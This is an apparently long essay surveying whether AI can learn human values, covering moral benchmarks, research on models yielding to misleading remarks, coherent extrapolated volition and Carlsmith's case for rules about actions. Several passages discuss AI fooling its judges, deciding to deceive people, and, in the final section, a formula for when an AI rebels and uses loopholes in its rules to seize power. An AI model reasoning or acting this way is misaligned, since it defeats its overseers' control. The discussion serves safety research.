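*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* supports the pessimistic side. The post argues that because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, a model that acts smart in training is likely to go on acting smart elsewhere, but that this does less to ensure that a model that acts aligned will go on acting aligned. The post also says that an AI's confusion about what its supervisors want is not the main obstacle. Millidge could accept much of this, because a system may judge outcomes well and still not act on its judgments.

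### What moral test sets leave out

Much of the evidence that models make good moral judgments comes from collections of questions with agreed answers. One of the best known is ETHICS, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2021 in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. It contains short scenarios about everyday morality, justice, duties and character, as well as pairs of experiences ranked by which is more pleasant. The researchers wanted clear answers, so they removed questions on which their labellers disagreed. They also included some longer stories from an internet forum, but only those on which the forum's voters overwhelmingly agreed.

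Removing disputed questions is a sensible way to build a test, because nobody can mark an answer wrong if half the markers think it is right. But a high score is then weak evidence of how a model would handle the removed questions. A model that had learned only the uncontroversial part of human moral views could get full marks, just like one that shared those views fully.

Tests of common sense, such as Winograd schemas, have the same limitation. The evidence that models have learned either common sense or values comes mainly from questions that people agree on.

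*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) used ETHICS to test whether models can tell good corrections from bad ones. Nine models answered factual and moral questions, each with two possible answers, and then answered again with a remark added that said, without giving reasons, that experts or most people favoured one of the answers. The study measured how often a model abandoned a wrong answer when the remark favoured the right one, and how often it abandoned a right answer when the remark favoured the wrong one.

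On factual questions, models accepted helpful remarks 40.2 percent of the time and misleading ones 31.8 percent, and the ratio of the two rates averaged 1.58 across models. On moral questions, the rates were 36.8 and 37.1 percent and the ratio averaged 1.04, so the models followed bad advice about as readily as good. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models have a stable reference point for facts but not for morals.

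The moral half of this result is hard to trust. Before any remarks, the models agreed with the moral labels only 50.3 percent of the time, about what chance would produce. GPT-4o scored 48.6 percent, although the questions came from a set built around clear cases. The two-answer format may have garbled the questions. If a model's views are unrelated to the labels, a remark that favours the label is as likely to contradict those views as to support them, so the ratio would be close to 1 even for a model with firm and sensible moral views.

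### Dilemmas that divide people

In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues report the largest study of how people around the world judge a disputed moral choice. Visitors to their website saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it should kill. The groups varied in nine ways, including the number and age of the people, whether they were crossing legally, and whether the group included pets. The site collected about 40 million decisions, in ten languages, from 233 countries and territories.

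Worldwide, people strongly preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. But the strength of these preferences varied among countries, which Awad and colleagues sorted into three broad clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in the cluster that included many East Asian countries, and the preference for humans over pets was weaker in the cluster that included much of Latin America. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were also more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

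The participants were volunteers with internet access, many of them young men, so the results do not represent whole populations. Even so, scorers trained on different countries' answers would make somewhat different choices. Majority preference does not necessarily settle the matter. A German government ethics commission had already concluded in 2017 that a car facing an unavoidable accident must not choose its victims by age, whatever the public prefers.

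In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) have since compared language models with people on real-life dilemmas. They collected 1,618 stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A language model rewrote each story so that the tested models would be less likely to recognise it. The stories had 51,776 human verdicts in all, an average of 32 each. The researchers asked each model about a story as many times as the story had human verdicts, and compared how often models and people called the behaviour acceptable.

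The models' judgments were close to people's when nearly everyone agreed. When people were almost evenly split, the GPT models differed from them by about 34 percentage points on average, and a panel of several models differed by about 30. The models often gave the same verdict repeatedly, usually that the behaviour was acceptable.

A model that always gave the majority's verdict would produce a pattern like this. It would differ from people by 5 points if 95 percent of them agreed, and by 45 points if 55 percent did. The widening gap is therefore evidence that models fail to reproduce human disagreement, which is a different fault from giving wrong verdicts. Russo and colleagues also found that models justified their verdicts with a narrower range of values than people did. The ten most common values made up 81.6 percent of those that models mentioned and 35.2 percent of those that people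 mentioned. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3 percent of the models' mentions and 5.5 percent of people's. The narrower range may matter more in unfamiliar cases, where a usually minor consideration can become decisive.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports similar results when models choose which patient should receive a transplant. Models often matched the majority in clear cases but diverged sharply when the choice involved a contested trade-off. They also tended to recommend one patient firmly even when people were divided.

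*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) covers milder disagreement, in scenarios where at least eight of ten people preferred the same action. When agreement was below 90 percent, even the strongest models chose the majority's action only about 80 to 85 percent of the time. If eight people in ten prefer an action, a randomly chosen person also matches the majority only 80 percent of the time. The strongest models were therefore about as typical as an ordinary person, which is roughly what Barnett claimed for GPT-4, although the paper describes the result as regular divergence from clear social norms.

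Optimization discards even more of the disagreement among raters. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer plan A and 40 percent prefer plan B. Under the usual formula for reward models, a well-fitted scorer will rate A higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. This small gap accurately reflects the split, but a machine that picks the highest-scoring plan will still choose A every time, just as it would if all the raters had preferred A.

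### People also disagree about common sense

In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) found that people disagree a great deal about common sense too. This makes disagreement about values a weaker reason to treat them differently from common sense. The study used ratings of 4,407 statements by 2,046 people, which Whiting and Watts had gathered for the earlier study that CSSLab's *Commonsensicality* summarises. Each participant rated 50 statements, saying whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would. Each statement had about 23 raters.

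The researchers scored each statement on both answers. For example, 19 of 22 people (86 percent) agreed that "Experience is imperative to run a country". The statement scored 73 for consensus, on a scale where an even split is 0 and unanimity is 100. It scored 95 for awareness, because 21 of the 22 correctly expected most people to agree. Its overall score is 83, the square root of the product of the two scores.

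Many statements scored lower than this one. Only 12 of 21 people agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up." When the researchers randomly split the participants into two halves and scored every statement separately in each, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.60, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is partly due to noise, because each half had only about a dozen ratings per statement. Models' predictions of which statements people agree on matched the human scores even less closely, with a correlation of 0.43 for the best of the 35 models and 0.13 for GPT-4o.

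Nguyen and colleagues also scored each model as if it were a participant. More than two-thirds of the models ranked below the median person, and the best ranked above 64.5 percent of people. The team also mentions audits of existing commonsense tests in which new raters contradicted up to a quarter of the official answers. The models in the study are fairly old, but the findings about people do not depend on them.

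These results count against a simple contrast between shared common sense and disputed values. But raters classed 2,805 of the 4,407 statements as opinions rather than facts, and 2,939 as being about social life rather than the physical world. One statement was "Justice without force is powerless, force without justice is tyrannical", which is not the kind of common sense that early AI programs struggled with. Some of the disagreement about common sense was therefore disagreement about values. Factual statements scored 9.4 points higher on average than opinions, and statements about the physical world also scored higher than those about social life.

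Some of these disagreements are also easier to resolve than others. Two people who disagree about whether plants can survive without light can test it by keeping a plant in a dark cupboard. But if they disagree about whether to go on trips only with people they love, another of the statements, each can try it and still hold the same opinion. Disputes like this, which experience may not settle, occur in both common sense and values, though they probably make up a larger share of disputes about values.

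### When an unusual case matters

A defender of the commonsense update might accept all this and still doubt that it matters much. Carlsmith points out that less clear cases are often less important. Someone who values life might wonder whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation is alive, and there may be no answer. Even if the pattern counts as alive, the features that make the question hard, such as its lack of a body and feelings, also mean it has less of what that person values in ordinary living things. People also often get philosophical questions wrong, from whether a remark was dishonest to whether a hot dog is a sandwich, usually without much harm.

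He thinks such mistakes threaten everything only if they lead people permanently down the wrong path. Killing everyone would do so, but an AI can recognise that as bad without subtle philosophy. Manipulation is one of his harder examples. A very capable AI might be able to predict that people will approve of a proposal if it is explained one way and reject it if it is explained another. The AI can't find out which explanation is manipulative just by asking them, because it has to choose an explanation in order to ask. Human judgment would normally settle such a question, but here people's answer depends on how the AI asks.

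Carlsmith also mentions early decisions about settling space, which later generations might be unable to reverse. Such decisions could depend on the answer to a puzzle in population ethics. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a population of very happy people with a much larger population of people whose lives are barely worth living. The second population is better by total well-being if it is large enough, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Some philosophers reject any theory that implies it, while others think people find it repugnant only because they cannot imagine very large numbers.

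Suppose an AI is planning a settlement with 1,000,000 units of resources and can decide how many people will live there. A person with one unit has a life that is neither good nor bad. Each time a person's share grows about 2.7 times, their well-being rises by one point, so a person with r units has well-being w = log r. The AI ranks plans by N^a × w, where N is the number of people and a is the weight it gives to numbers. This formula gives total well-being if a is 1, average well-being if a is 0, and a compromise for values in between. Calculus shows that the best plan gives each person a well-being of 1/a.

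| Weight on numbers (a) | People in the best plan | Units per person | Well-being per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 368,000 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 135,000 | 7.4 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 6,700 | 148 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 45 | 22,000 | 10 |

As with totals and averages earlier, these rules can rank options differently only when the population changes. A policy that increased the population by 1 percent without affecting anyone's well-being would score 1 percent higher under the first rule and 0.1 percent higher under the last. Ordinary decisions therefore give a learner very little evidence about a. But the highest-scoring plans for the settlement under these rules differ in population by a factor of about 8,000.

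The formula's logarithm is a belief about how much resources improve people's lives, and it can be checked against the settlers' actual well-being. The weight the formula gives to the number of people is a value, because the planners could observe everything that happened in a settlement of 45 people and in one of 368,000 and still disagree about which was better.

The computer pattern is hard to classify because it has so little of what makes life valuable. The settlement is unfamiliar because nobody has yet had the power to decide how many people will exist in a new world, and that power also makes the decision important. Carlsmith's point holds for cases like the pattern but not for cases like the settlement, more of which could go from thought experiments to real decisions as technology advances.

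A machine could limit the damage by compromising when people disagree about the rule. Suppose some people hold the rule with a = 1 and others the rule with a = 0.1. The plan for 45 people achieves only about 0.1 percent of what was possible by the first group's standard, and the plan for 368,000 achieves about 25 percent by the second group's. The compromise plan for 135,000 achieves about 74 percent by the first standard and 45 percent by the second, so neither group loses nearly everything. But the machine would compromise only if its learned values recorded the disagreement, and in the studies of real dilemmas models tended to replace it with a single answer.

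## What people would value after reflection

People who disagree about how many settlers a new world should have might agree if they knew more and thought about it longer. People might also change their minds about things nearly everyone now agrees on, as most societies have done about slavery. So an AI that has learned what people currently say about right and wrong may not have learned what they would think after reflection.

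### Two meanings of "human values"

One reader of Barnett's post suggested that he and MIRI were talking past each other because they meant different things by "human values". One meaning is what people say when asked what they care about or what they would do in some situation. The other is what they would endorse after learning more and thinking for longer. *Reflective extrapolation* means working out values in this second sense.

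A language model trained only on what people in Britain wrote before 1700 could accurately reproduce their opinions of the slave trade, but it would need some further ability to predict that their descendants would condemn it.

The reader thought that anyone could get values in the first sense by asking GPT-4 or a random person. Finding values in the second sense would require new concepts and arguments, so it would be about as hard as making scientific discoveries and far beyond GPT-4. This judgment was about a 2023 model, and it applies less as models get better at original research. The reader also wondered whether the second sense refers to anything definite.

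Yudkowsky has used the second sense at least sometimes. In 2008 he wrote that no training data could fully mark out a category like "good", because people have not imagined most of the borderline cases and would have to argue about them first. Barnett uses the first sense. A footnote to *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* describes Yudkowsky's proposal for the second as something to hope for in an ideal world where every part of alignment is solved, not as the minimum for avoiding extinction. Barnett also wrote that MIRI had advised developers to start with systems that carry out limited tasks and so need a less complete grasp of human values.

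This is a fair defence of what Barnett claimed, but it also means that GPT-4's good answers are mostly evidence about the first sense. Whether people need the second sense depends on what they plan to use the AI for.

### Reflective equilibrium

The best-known account of moral reflection is *reflective equilibrium*, which the philosopher John Rawls named in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls starts from considered judgments, which people make confidently, when they are calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. He then looks for general principles that would lead to the same judgments, and revises the judgments and principles until they fit together. A new case or argument can later upset this fit.

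As Carlsmith describes the method, a principle can gain support from fitting people's intuitions, from being simple, or from being appealing in itself. Philosophers who weigh these considerations differently may reach different conclusions.

Suppose someone believes that it is wrong to pay for great suffering in return for a small pleasure, that buying bacon does exactly this, and that there is nothing wrong with buying bacon. At least one of these beliefs must be false. Visiting some pig farms might show that the second is. But if the visit confirms that the pigs suffer greatly, the person has to give up either the first belief or the third. Either choice would make their beliefs consistent, so knowing more about the farms doesn't settle which to make. The choice may depend on whether their parents kept pigs, or on which argument they hear first.

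Rawls left open whether everyone would reach the same reflective equilibrium. A philosopher describing one person's sense of justice can reasonably postpone that question. It is more pressing for anyone who wants to give a machine the resulting values as its goal.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent machine should do what humanity would want after idealized reflection. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and decides to take box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's *volition* is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was, and Yudkowsky thinks a helpful machine should be guided by that rather than by Fred's decision.

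The machine would predict what people would want under four improved conditions:

- They knew more, as when Fred learns which box holds the diamond.
- They thought faster, which Yudkowsky stretches to include thinking better. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see a much simpler way after another week's thought.
- They were more like the people they wish they were. Fred decides to kill a man named Steve and says that Steve is dangerous. In fact Fred hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so the killing is not part of his volition.
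- They had grown up further together. People's values develop through contact with others, so the machine shouldn't predict what each person would become alone in a padded cell.

The machine would then act on wishes that it could predict reliably and that people largely shared. A strong and settled preference held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 percent, so this is not a majority vote. The machine should also replace this procedure if people's extrapolated wishes were for a different one.

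Yudkowsky names three things that can go wrong with an extrapolation. *Spread* is unpredictability in what someone would want. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone wants a banana only if nobody gives them one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today. All three should make the machine more cautious, especially about doing things rather than preventing them. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists. If human wishes turn out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the machine should fail visibly and safely, for instance by shutting itself down.

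He intended this only as a starting point. The programmers would not have to get the method exactly right, as long as it worked well enough to find out what people would want in its place. This is appealing because nobody is likely to get it exactly right. But it assumes that a slightly wrong first version would lead to a better second one, when it could lead to a worse one.

### Doubts about a single result

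Yudkowsky raised several of the doubts himself. In a second version of the story, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and someone asks what he would want an AI's code to look like. He would need years of education before he could answer. Yudkowsky says possible versions of Fred would probably write different AIs, and that today's Fred might not recognise any of them.

*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* similarly contrasts a hunter-gatherer who cares about hunting well and becoming chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a large random board in Conway's Game of Life would end up empty. (The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules.) An education that turned the hunter-gatherer into the computer scientist would give him new things to care about as well as new facts. It is hard to say whether these new concerns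 were part of what he wanted all along or the education replaced his values with someone else's.

Yudkowsky also thought it unlikely that there was a single moral theory for everyone to discover. Different reasonable definitions of volition might each lead to a different endpoint, a final definition that approves of itself. He was willing to accept this if every endpoint was a good place to live. This is sensible, but it requires a meaning of "good" that does not come from the endpoints, since each would count as best by its own standards.

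People also cannot simply reject the result if it seems horrible. Yudkowsky expects even a very good future to contain something that would horrify people today, much as interracial marriage would have disgusted most Americans in 1800. He considers appointing a broad-minded "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no, but does not decide whether this would be wise. A judge from 1800 might well have said no to the present. But if people always accepted results that appalled them, they would have no protection against an extrapolation that had gone wrong.

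### Pointing at people or at a model of them

Soares thinks the best way to tell a machine what is good is probably the indirect approach he mentioned to Barnett, which is to tell it to work out what people would want on reflection. He often talks about the fragility of values because most audiences notice that difficulty first, but he does not think learning values is especially hard if this indirect approach works. He thinks the difficulty in this part of the problem is getting the instruction right.

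A developer might tell a superintelligent machine to optimize whatever a language model's picture of a human would find worth optimizing. Soares expects this would probably turn out significantly worse than using the judgment of a real, careful person, or some suitable combination of everyone's. The language model may be slightly wrong about how people reflect or do philosophy, and he thinks such flaws would compound into large differences in what the pictured human finally wants.

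Fred's boxes help explain why. A machine told to get Fred what he would want can look inside the boxes or ask him questions, and further evidence will correct its mistakes about him. A machine told to get whatever a stored profile of Fred would want has no reason to correct the profile, even when it can see that Fred is miserable. Barnett's proposal to use a model's answers as the value function is closer to the stored profile. The developers could keep improving the model, but a machine optimizing for the model's answers would have no reason to help them.

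When an instruction refers to a real person, such as Fred, changing him might be easier for the machine than satisfying him. The instruction therefore has to specify which version of Fred it refers to and which influences on him count as reflection. Yudkowsky's conditions are an attempt to do this.

Soares offered Barnett a test in which a model trained only on data up to 1990 is asked what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect the models then in development to come up with anything like Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, or the similar indirect proposals he credited to Nick Beckstead and Paul Christiano. He called the test tangential because such proposals contain very little of what is worth wanting. People invent them after noticing how hard it is to name good outcomes directly, so a model that invented one unaided would show some ability to think deeply about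 the problem.

The 1990 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds. By then, philosophers including Richard Brandt and Peter Railton had already argued that what is good for a person is roughly what they would want if they were fully informed, and in 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good had described a machine far more intelligent than any human. Combining these ideas would be some achievement, but the model would not have to invent the central one. Failure would be more informative if the model were otherwise as capable as a current one, which may be hard to achieve because there is much less text from before 1990 to train it on.

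### Whether small errors grow or shrink

Soares's argument depends on errors compounding. Suppose a model's picture of human values starts with an error of 0.01, on a scale where 1 means wanting a completely different kind of future. If each step of reflection multiplies the error by g, the error after k steps is 0.01 × g^k. The table compares an error that grows by half at each step (g = 1.5) with one that shrinks by a fifth (g = 0.8).

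| Steps of reflection | Error that grows by half | Error that shrinks by a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.002 |
| 12 | 1.30 | 0.0007 |

If errors grow with each step of reflection, more accurate training helps little, because halving the initial error delays the point where it becomes a problem by less than two steps. If errors shrink, even a large initial error becomes small, falling from 0.5 to about 0.03 after 12 steps. The model may also reflect in a slightly wrong way, which adds a new error at each step. When errors shrink, new errors of 0.01 per step never add up to more than about 0.05.

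Real reflection is unlikely to multiply every error by the same amount. It might remove most differences, even large ones, but enlarge a few small ones until they lead to very different conclusions. The person with the bacon is in a position where a small difference could have this effect. So the average growth of errors may be a poor guide to the decisions that matter most.

Developers could get some evidence from a simple experiment in which they give many copies of a model the same moral question, vary the order of the arguments, and see whether the copies' conclusions move together or apart as they continue to think. Conclusions that move apart would show that small differences are growing, but agreement would be less clear evidence because the copies share the same training and could all be approaching the same mistake.

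A better test would compare the model with people. In a deliberative poll, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of citizens answers questions about an issue, receives balanced information about it, discusses it for a weekend or so, and then answers the same questions again. A model could predict both sets of answers. If it predicted the later answers much less accurately than the earlier ones, that would suggest it captures people's opinions better than how they revise them. Kim and Flanigan's experiment does not test this, because it gave the models no arguments.

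Even good results would cover only days of discussion about familiar subjects, while Yudkowsky's extrapolation might cover the equivalent of centuries. History covers longer periods, and the spread of opposition to slavery is some evidence that people with very different starting points can converge. But societies also come to agree because one conquers or outtrades the others. An ancient Egyptian would object to much of modern morality, including its neglect of the gods. Modern people tend to assume that enough reflection would have led the Egyptian to agree with them, but they would assume this even if it were false.

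### The same problem between people

Carlsmith distinguishes value fragility from what he calls extremely non-convergent reflection, the claim that people who start out slightly different end up with different values after reflection. In the example with the table, non-convergence is about whether an initial error ends at 1.3 or 0.0007, while fragility is about how much damage an error of a given size does.

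Either claim could be true without the other. Reflection might bring everyone with a roughly human psychology to exactly the same values, while a machine with slightly different values would create a terrible future. Or reflection might leave people with somewhat different values, but each person's ideal future might be one the others would also enjoy. If both claims are true, people have as much reason to fear one another's ideal futures as they do a machine's.

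Carlsmith points out that the usual argument for fragility isn't limited to machines. He uses the writer Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco area. Several lines share a track through the middle of the network, so a passenger travelling there can take any of them, but the lines later separate and end far apart. For example, classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care mainly about preventing suffering. They give similar advice about everyday life, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might leave it empty.

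Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a future of people having wonderful experiences inside simulations, or of one perfect experience repeated forever. Yudkowsky has described futures like these as losing almost everything of value. Yudkowsky and the friends might agree if they reflected long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Soares has predicted that the first powerful AI systems will be tangled messes whose final goals depend on the details of how they resolve their internal conflicts. Carlsmith thinks human minds fit this description too.

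People have similar bodies and brains and share many basic emotional reactions, which gives them some reason to expect more agreement with one another than with a machine. One commenter in a related discussion guessed there is about a 70 percent chance that most people's values would end up quite close together after very long reflection. The same commenter thought that Claude Opus 4 might already agree more closely with some alignment researchers than most people would after a day's thought. These are guesses, but they suggest that "human" and "machine" may not be the most useful way to group minds by their values.

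Carlsmith thinks a great many humans would create a far better future than a machine that cared only about making paperclips, so he does not conclude that people are hopelessly far apart. If he is right, a model whose values fall within the human range may be good enough, as Grace argued. Soares's advice to refer to careful people becomes harder to follow if Carlsmith is wrong, because the choice of people would decide almost everything. An argument against learned values therefore has to explain why a model's small differences from people are more dangerous than people's differences from one another. Compounding errors could explain this, but only if errors in the model's picture of a person grow faster than the differences between two people.

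### Whether an AI would reflect as people do

Carlsmith treats philosophy as extending concepts to new cases, which reflection on values also requires. He divides the problem of getting AI to do this well into capability (whether the AI can reason about such cases as people would) and disposition (whether it does).

He considers capability the lesser worry. An AI that is better than people at every kind of thinking will also be better at philosophy, and will know how people would extend their ideas about honesty or manipulation to a new case. It might still extend its own ideas differently. The main exception is that developers may want help with philosophical questions from earlier systems that are not yet very good at them.

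The flaws that Soares describes come mostly from a model's imperfect knowledge of how people reflect. If Carlsmith is right, more capable models will have fewer of them. But a superintelligent machine instructed to follow an older model's picture of humanity would still repeat the older model's mistakes, however well it understood people itself.

Disposition is harder to test. Developers can check an AI's general forecasting ability on short-term predictions, even if they can't wait for the long-term ones. In ethics, they can find out which conclusions people later accept, but they can't directly check whether those conclusions are right. Carlsmith thinks this could make human-like philosophy harder to get from an AI than other hard-to-check research, though he expects many of the same methods to help.

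He doesn't think the AI has to match people exactly, since slight oddities in its idea of honesty, or in how it extends that idea, might never matter in practice. However, philosophy matters most in borderline cases, where both the concept and the way of extending it need to be closest to human ones. An AI that starts out committed to honesty might also decide, after further thought, that something else outweighs it, and begin to deceive people.

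People may also overestimate how easily concepts extend to new cases. When someone wonders whether a strange future would count as "human flourishing", they imagine it from several angles and notice how they feel about it each time. Their answer depends largely on these reactions, even if it seems to follow from the concept alone. An AI that had learned the concept without the reactions would have less information for judging such a future.

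Current models do better than this argument might suggest, since they can discuss quite unusual moral cases in detail and often sensibly. Sceptics answer that these cases are not really new to the models, because people have already written a great deal of science fiction about them. Human reactions are also an unreliable guide, since they did not stop people from accepting slavery for most of history. Much of the later change in attitudes came from arguments that people wrote down, so a model can learn from them.

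### How science revises common sense

Common sense also has a version that people would accept only after learning more. Most people would add the speeds of a spacecraft and its probe, for example, but would answer differently after a course in relativity. The method of reflective equilibrium was itself first applied to reasoning about evidence, not ethics. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman described how such reasoning moves back and forth between general rules and particular judgments.

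Language models can reproduce both versions of common sense because physicists have already written down the second. A model trained only on text from before 1900 would presumably add the speeds, as people did then. Models can also learn the revisions that people have already made to their values, such as the rejection of slavery. A fair comparison would therefore test whether a model can anticipate revisions that nobody has yet written about. If a model did this in physics, it would show that it is capable of going beyond what people have written, but not that it would revise moral ideas in a way that people would accept.

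People sometimes also have a choice about their concepts after a scientific discovery. In the 1920s the physicist Arthur Eddington wrote that his table was mostly empty space, and contrasted it with the solid table of everyday life. The philosopher Susan Stebbing objected that if a table isn't solid, the word "solid" has lost its meaning, since people learn the word from things like tables. They could have agreed on every measurement of the table and still disagreed about the word. Carlsmith suggests that when the scientific picture changes, there may be no true answer about whether some concepts still apply, and that the answer may depend partly on whether people are disposed to keep using them.

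How people define "death" could matter much more than whether they call tables solid, which a carpenter can leave undecided and still build a table. Suppose a machine could scan a person, destroy the body and build an exact copy elsewhere. Everyone might agree about what happens to each atom and still disagree about whether the machine transports people or kills them. An AI that planned to move a population this way would have to use one of these concepts, and it could not find out which one its passengers would choose by learning more physics.

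## Whether an AI's values have to withstand strong optimization

A slightly wrong value does the most harm when a machine searches for whatever that value rates highest. People don't seem to use their own values this way. Someone who loves their brother doesn't go through every possible action to find the one that scores highest for brotherly love. If an AI's values worked the way people's do, or if developers could limit the search, its values might not have to be right about extreme cases.

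### Values that steer a search

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thinks it is usually a mistake to talk about maximizing a value. In his account, a value is a set of influences on decisions that experience has built up, each active in certain situations. A person who values candy has thousands of small dispositions, such as reaching for a sweet in sight or planning to get one when hungry. The person would still value candy if one of these disappeared, or if they had to be a little hungrier before it took effect. Nothing in the person's head scores every possible future for candy, so a search has nothing to maximize. Instead, the person's values direct their thinking about how to get candy.

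He illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to take school seriously. If she made her son care about her verdict on whether he is working hard, he would gain from any plan that fooled her, so her verdict would have to be right about every plan he could think of. If she made him care about working hard instead, he would have no reason to fool her. Barnett's idea of connecting a maximizer to a learned judge is closer to the case where the son cares about her verdict.

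Turner also expects a thoughtful agent to guard against its own errors. A machine that values diamonds might realise that imagining a brilliant swindler in detail could lead it to approve a foolish plan. It would expect this to leave it with fewer diamonds, so it would work on better ways of making them instead. Similarly, a kind man who knows that he becomes violent in a particular holiday home can stay away from it.

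Turner then considers his own brother, who cares about him in an ordinary, imperfect way. He thinks that if his brother became a superintelligent dictator, the future would still contain much of what Turner values, though it might be bad for other reasons. Anyone who believes that imperfect values always lead to a worthless future under strong optimization must either reject that prediction or say that the brother's care is perfect. Turner wrote this in 2022 and later called the presentation somewhat confused, but the example is still a difficulty for that belief.

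Turner's argument explains why an agent would avoid fooling itself, but not why it would avoid outcomes that only others object to, so it is much less reassuring about a machine whose values differ from people's. Suppose the diamond machine's idea of a diamond also covers cubic zirconia, a cheap imitation. It will probably make zirconia, and reflection won't stop it, because by its own standards nothing has gone wrong. The same goes for a machine that has learned to maximize average well-being when people wanted the total.

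The brother seems safe partly because his psychology is nearly the same as Turner's. Evolution gave people a tendency to care about relatives, and an AI would have to acquire something similar from its training. Turner answers that evolution explains where this care came from but not why it still works in a world so unlike the one it evolved in. This fair point suggests that sturdy values can arise without anyone specifying them exactly. But nobody has observed a brother with unlimited power, and people's guesses about how they or their relatives would use such power are weak evidence.

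An agent also has to compare plans somehow, even if it never computes a score. If it compares enough of them, it will tend to choose plans it likes partly by mistake. Turner accepts this, and says that if he rated an enormous number of plans for improving himself, the top-rated one might be worse than doing nothing, so he wouldn't choose that way. This is sensible, but it protects his values only because he searches less.

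Training is also a search. In the OpenAI experiments described earlier, quality fell when researchers trained models against a scorer, whether or not the models were maximizing anything. A developer who wants a model like the son who cares about work still has to reward it for something. Training will strengthen whatever dispositions earn that reward, which may include a disposition to fool the judge.

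### Rules about actions

Carlsmith accepts more of the objection than Turner does. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), he grants that a slightly wrong long-term goal, optimized hard enough, leads to a world with almost nothing that people value. He concludes that developers should avoid building an AI with such a goal. Yudkowsky uses the term *sovereign* for an AI that people could trust to optimize the whole future without correction. Carlsmith would rather have AIs that follow instructions safely, which includes not resisting shutdown and not trying to seize power. He points out that even a sovereign with perfect values would probably take over the world, though it would then use its power well.

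Safe instruction-following depends mainly on rules about actions. Suppose an AI's goal is that people tell as few lies as possible. It might tell one lie to prevent ten, or take control of the newspapers. An AI with a rule against lying would instead reject any action that is a lie, even if refusing to lie now led it to tell five lies later. It only needs an action that is honest enough, so it doesn't search for the most honest action possible.

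Carlsmith thinks a value can tolerate more error when an AI uses it to filter out actions than when the AI pursues it as a goal. He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs in some other cases. The second AI may be just as safe if the two concepts also agree in the dangerous cases it meets. Similarly, two accountants might disagree about whether a surprise party involves lying, and a company could still trust both with its books.

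His other comparison is with image classifiers. Doctored pictures fool them, but they can still be reliable enough for practical use, even on photographs unlike those they were trained on. Recognising a cat in an unusual photograph is much easier than finding the most catlike image possible, and Soares had the second kind of task in mind when he objected to the comparison with faces.

Carlsmith doubts that an AI would cause a disaster even if it did look for the most schmonest action. The action might be peculiar, but there is no obvious reason it would involve conquering the world. Long-term goals are different, because more power helps with almost any of them. He says people have argued, though not very rigorously, that small errors in a goal ruin the outcome, but he has seen no comparable argument that small errors in an AI's rules would lead it to seize power.

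How much a filter's errors matter depends on what the AI is searching for. Suppose a million plans pass an AI's honesty check, including ten dishonest ones, and the AI then picks the plan that will earn the most money. If honesty has nothing to do with earnings, the chance that it picks a dishonest plan is 1 in 100,000, even though it has searched all million. But dishonesty sometimes pays very well, and if a dishonest plan earns the most, the AI is certain to pick it.

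When Carlsmith gave a talk on these ideas in December 2025, someone in the audience suggested that image classifiers seem reliable only because nothing is searching for their mistakes, and that more capable AIs might search much more. Carlsmith agreed that intense search is a reason to worry. He thought it would be less of a problem for rules used as filters, but he did not claim that it would be no problem.

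### How an AI could get round its rules

In Carlsmith's account, four things determine whether an AI will turn against the people in charge of it. They are how much it wants the power it could gain, how content it is with the best permitted option, how strongly it objects to the methods it would have to use, and how much it minds failing. A simple formula can combine them. Let G be how much better success would be than the best permitted option, p the chance of success, L the cost of failure and C the AI's aversion to breaking its rules. The AI rebels if

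pG − (1 − p)L − C > 0.

If G is 10, p is 50 percent, L is 4 and C is 5, the total is −2, so the AI obeys. If it then finds a method its rules don't cover, C drops to 0, the total rises to 3 and the AI rebels. Researchers call this the problem of the nearest unblocked neighbour. For example, an AI that will not lie may find it can mislead people just as well with carefully chosen truths. The more ways there are to seize power, the more likely the rules are to miss one.

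Carlsmith notes that an AI whose rules matched human moral ideals perfectly could still look for an honest way to take over. Teaching the AI a better concept of honesty would therefore not be enough. Developers would also need to rule out many other ways of taking over, or keep the AI in a position where few of them would work.

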